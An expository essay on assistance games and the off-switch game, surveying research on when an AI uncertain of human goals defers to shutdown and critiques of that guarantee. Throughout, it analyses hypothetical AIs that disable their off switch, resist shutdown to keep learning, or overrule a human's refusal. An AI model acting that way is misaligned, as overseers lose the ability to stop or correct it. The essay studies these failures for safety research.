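If a person has a settled goal and an AI can gather evidence about it, the AI might ask before acting and stop when the person tells it to, even if nobody programmed it to do so. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley think the AI's doubt about the goal could produce this behaviour. Critics reply that the doubt goes away over time and that the behaviour depends on assumptions real AI systems may not meet.

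### Games in which only the human knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the Berkeley researchers' basic model, the assistance game, which it calls a CIRL game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and share a utility function, which depends on a parameter θ that represents the goal. Only the human knows θ and can choose actions based on it. The robot has only a prior over the possible values of θ and a record of what has happened so far.

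The robot's score depends on the human's real goal, so it gains nothing by merely seeming helpful. The human has a reason to act in ways that reveal the goal, because the human benefits when the robot succeeds. But like any value learner, the robot interprets the human's acts using a likelihood, a model of how probable each act is under each possible goal, and that model may be wrong.

### The off-switch game

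In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small assistance game to study when a robot will let a human stop it. The robot has a plan and three options: carry out the plan at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off; or propose the plan and wait for the human to approve it or press the switch.

Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human, only she knows which, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1 on average. If the robot waits and she never errs, she will approve the plan when it is worth +10 and press the switch when it is worth −8. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot waits and does not disable the switch.

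The result depends on why the robot might be switched off. If lightning triggered the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. The human also stops the robot half the time, but only when the plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a human who never errs is at least as good as the other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, however confident it is that the plan is good.

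People do err. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth

0.5 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.5 × e × (−8) = 5 − 9e

This beats acting at once only if e is below 4/9, or about 44%. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula that covers any beliefs and any pattern of errors:

P(good) · P(approve | good) · G + P(bad) · P(approve | bad) · B

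G is the average value of the plan if it is good, and B is its average value if it is bad. Rejecting a good plan and approving a bad one may not matter equally. Waiting is worth 4 if the human rejects a fifth of good plans but never approves a bad one, and 4.2 if she approves a fifth of bad plans but never rejects a good one. If she approves everything, waiting is worth 1, the same as acting at once.

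A robot that is more confident in its plan will tolerate fewer errors:

| Credence that the plan is worth +10 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate above which the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8 | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

Sometimes a robot should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the child has little idea when it would be safe to stop.

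Designers could keep a robot deferential by making it less confident than its evidence warrants, but this would also make it less useful. In simulations from *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot produced the most value when its doubt matched the evidence. Excessive doubt did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot that ignores most of what it knows about its owner's preferences will often propose the wrong action.

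### Why deference fades as the agent learns

In the off-switch game, the human's answer is the robot's only evidence about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of evidence might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting for her answer is worth 4.1. But if the robot could work out the right answer from her old emails 98% of the time, acting on its own conclusion would be worth 5 − 9 × 0.02 = 4.82.

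Each thing the robot learns this way tends to move it down the table. When it expects to learn nothing more, it acts on its best estimate, or on the mixture of goals if some doubt remains. It then has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. Critics call this the "problem of fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces the objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization.

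An AI that expects to learn more later may resist shutdown before it has learned anything. Suppose it is unsure which of two goals people have, and anything it does now would score 5. People know their own goal, and would score 6 if they shut the AI down and carried on without it. If those were the only options, the AI would accept shutdown. But if it could watch people for a month, learn their goal and then score 9, it would do better to stay on.

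Designers could try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it will never learn the goal, but that would also remove its reason to defer. The AI waits for a person's decision only because it thinks the decision reveals something about the goal, and if people's decisions reveal their goal, the AI can learn it by watching them.

Deference could last longer if people still have information that the AI can't get elsewhere. A parent knows far more than a baby, but will still stop fastening a coat when the baby cries. But the parent treats the cry as evidence of pain, and will go ahead with a vaccination even if the baby cries.

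Shah isn't persuaded that fully updated deference is a serious problem. In the discussion of *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, Shah accepts that an AI that had finished learning would prevent people from shutting it down. But Shah thinks this would be fine if the AI's candidate goals included the right one and it interpreted its evidence correctly: "It would be aligned but not corrigible." A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. If the AI really knows that a plan is worth +10 to someone, she would be mistaken, by her own standards, to stop the AI from carrying it out.

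This answers the objection only for an AI whose estimate is right. People want an off switch largely in case the estimate is wrong, and an AI can be just as confident in a wrong estimate as in a right one. The 2022 essay describes a hypothetical AI that sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Because it is unsure only about the colour, it has a reason to ask people which colour they like but no reason to ask whether they want paperclips.

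### When the AI starts with the wrong candidates

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can have this effect. An AI can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and can tell the AI what to do. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers mistyped a sign and the AI values the risky route at 2 + 52θ instead.

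A faulty AI values the risky route at either 2 or 54, so it takes that route whatever the human says. It loses 50 points in the 5% of cases where it is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No one can gain more than 2 in the other cases, so people would be better off not using the AI.

Adding an off switch to the risky route doesn't help because the faulty AI, though still uncertain about θ, prefers continuing to stopping under both values. If the programmers instead hard-code it to obey shutdown orders, the human can tell it to take the safe route and order a shutdown if it doesn't. This is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

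Even the hard-coded AI fails if it can avoid the place where the switch works. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it has no fault. Carey also tries compensating the AI for stopping, a simple version of Armstrong's indifference method. This works if avoiding the switch would leave the AI worse off, but not if it would leave the AI even slightly better off.

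A wrong prior can do the same damage as a mistyped sign. Suppose a plan is really worth −8, but the robot considers only +10 and +2 possible and gives each a credence of 0.5. The robot then values acting at once at 6 and waiting at 6 × (1 − e), where e is the chance it assigns to human error. If e is above zero, it will act without waiting, and it would interpret a press of the switch as a human error.

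Carey's cases show only that the guarantee can fail, not how often designers would make the mistakes that cause it to fail. But the guarantee holds only if the utility function, the prior and the updating method are all correct, and an off switch is mainly useful when something has gone wrong. Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small part of the program, which people could check separately.

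### Other assumptions behind the guarantee

The off-switch result resembles Good's theorem about the value of free evidence. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that both results assume a lot about the agent.

The argument that doubt makes an agent ask and defer depends on the agent maximizing expected utility. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact credences may refuse it too. Neth thinks designers could have good reasons to build either kind of agent, since many people are cautious in the same ways.

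The agent must also be certain that it will update its credences correctly. If it thinks there is any chance it will update badly, then in some situations it does better to avoid the evidence. Exact updating can require an impractical amount of computation, and any physical machine can malfunction. A sufficiently advanced AI would probably know this about itself.

The theorem assumes that learning changes only the agent's credences, so it doesn't apply if asking people about a plan changes what they want. An AI might even have an incentive to give people preferences that are easier to satisfy.

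Finally, the human's answer must reveal her real preference. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answers are always correct, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she misleads Rob with probability ε, asking is worth

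0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

So Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. Alice might mislead Rob because of a bad phone line, or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

Rob is still willing to hear Alice's answer, but if ε is 2%, he would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth concludes that an AI can value information from people without deferring to them.

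Neth agrees that Rob is right to overrule an unreliable "no" if his prior is reasonable, but points out that the off-switch game was supposed to make people safe without requiring designers to get every detail of the AI's values right. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right instead. Neth also accepts that an AI might defer most of the time, but the effects of one refusal could be irreversible, as when an AI goes ahead with a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

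The original game also lasts only one decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a robot that has 100 rounds and two possible acts. If the robot proposes the first act and the human tells it to shut off, the robot learns that this act is bad, but it may stay on to propose the second. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut off" solves this problem, because an order to shut off then implies that the second act is bad too.

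Longer plans are harder for people to judge, so the robot will expect more human errors. It could ask about one small step at a time, but a robot that asks permission to pick up each mug is almost useless. When the robot is 99% sure that a plan is good, even a faultless answer is worth only 0.08 points, and it will not ask if the interruption would lose more points than that. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes the way these robots fail as somewhat reassuring, because they usually wait or switch to another proposal and are unlikely to carry out the act that the human has just rejected. One commenter doubted that this would help if the robot's model of human behaviour was wrong.

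Private information can make an AI defer less even if the human is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss. When each knows something the other doesn't, the best joint strategy may have the AI sometimes act alone. Giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an AI in an assistance game will shut down when it should, including that the AI knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

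Some researchers therefore look for reasons for an AI to defer other than doubt about human preferences. Benavoli and colleagues use incomplete preferences and give shutdown commands absolute priority. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five separate utility functions in strict order of priority. They include deference, keeping the off switch accessible and telling the truth, and the reward for doing its task comes last.

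### A builder with more than 10^400 possible goals

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only when there were few possible goals, usually fewer than twenty. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger game, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block, so there are over 10^400 possible goals. Each correct change to the building earns one point, and each incorrect change loses one.

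Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly. But they warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant with a separate reward may try to stop the person from building so it can place the blocks itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any human. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves, then chooses a move that does well on average across the blueprints it considers likely.

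The best PPO assistant built 7.2% of the house when working with a simulated person, while the AssistanceZero assistant built 27%. The simulated person made 200 changes when building alone, 191 with the PPO assistant and 158 with AssistanceZero.

To train an assistant that would work with real people, the researchers needed a realistic model of how people build. They recorded five people in 18 sessions and compared eight models. The models that assumed people build almost optimally predicted real moves badly and built much too fast. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted moves well but built too slowly. The best model combined imitation with planning ahead.

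Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like today's commercial systems. One predicted the person's next move and made it for them, much like a code-completion tool. Another was given extra training to imitate an expert human helper.

| Assistant | Changes made by the simulated person | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
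| Predicts the next move | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Finally, 16 people each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer changes with AssistanceZero than alone.

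The participants particularly liked how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others. An assistant that is unsure of the goal should respond like this. But the assistant couldn't ask questions, since it could only move, place blocks, break them or do nothing. It also had no off switch, so the experiment didn't test whether it would accept being shut down.

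### Assistants that can ask

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask when a request was unclear, and no reason to fool the user, because the judge would know the real task.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to conversations of this kind. Its assistant represents the user's possible goals in ordinary language and asks a question when the answer is likely to be worth having. The researchers gave the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user in the tests, because no real assistant will have a perfect model of its users.

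Other recent work studies how to infer a goal without asking. *MindZero* (2026) includes a helper that watches someone look for two blocks of particular colours. The helper can't help much if it waits too long to guess which blocks the person wants, but it may have to undo its work if it guesses too early. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a building task with two possible target shapes. When the person places a block to one side, the robot can infer which shape she wants only if she would have placed the block elsewhere for the other shape. The robot therefore has to consider her whole strategy as well as the move she made.

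The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) writes the code that is easy to predict and leaves the important design decisions to the person, without trying to infer the person's goal. This resembles the advice to keep one's options open when unsure of a goal, except that the assistant keeps the person's options open rather than its own.

### From building plans to final goals

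AssistanceZero answers one practical objection to assistance games, that an AI couldn't keep track of enough possible goals to make them useful. It keeps track of the possibilities without listing them, by predicting the intended building one block at a time. But the task avoided most of the difficulties in learning a final goal. The researchers could correct the network's predictions because they knew the right blueprint for every training session, whereas nobody can check guesses about people's final goals this way.

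The candidate goals were also suitable from the start. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses. If a player had wanted to leave the site empty, an assistant trained only on houses might have kept building, much like Carey's faulty AI. The only measure of success was the number of correct blocks, so the assistant never had to weigh a larger kitchen against a better view.

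A house is usually a means to something else, such as comfort or impressing the neighbours. An assistant can complete a blueprint without knowing which of these matters to the owner, but it would need to know before suggesting a different house. The researchers also picked the participants' houses for them and kept the blueprint fixed, whereas real builders often change their minds when they see the walls go up.
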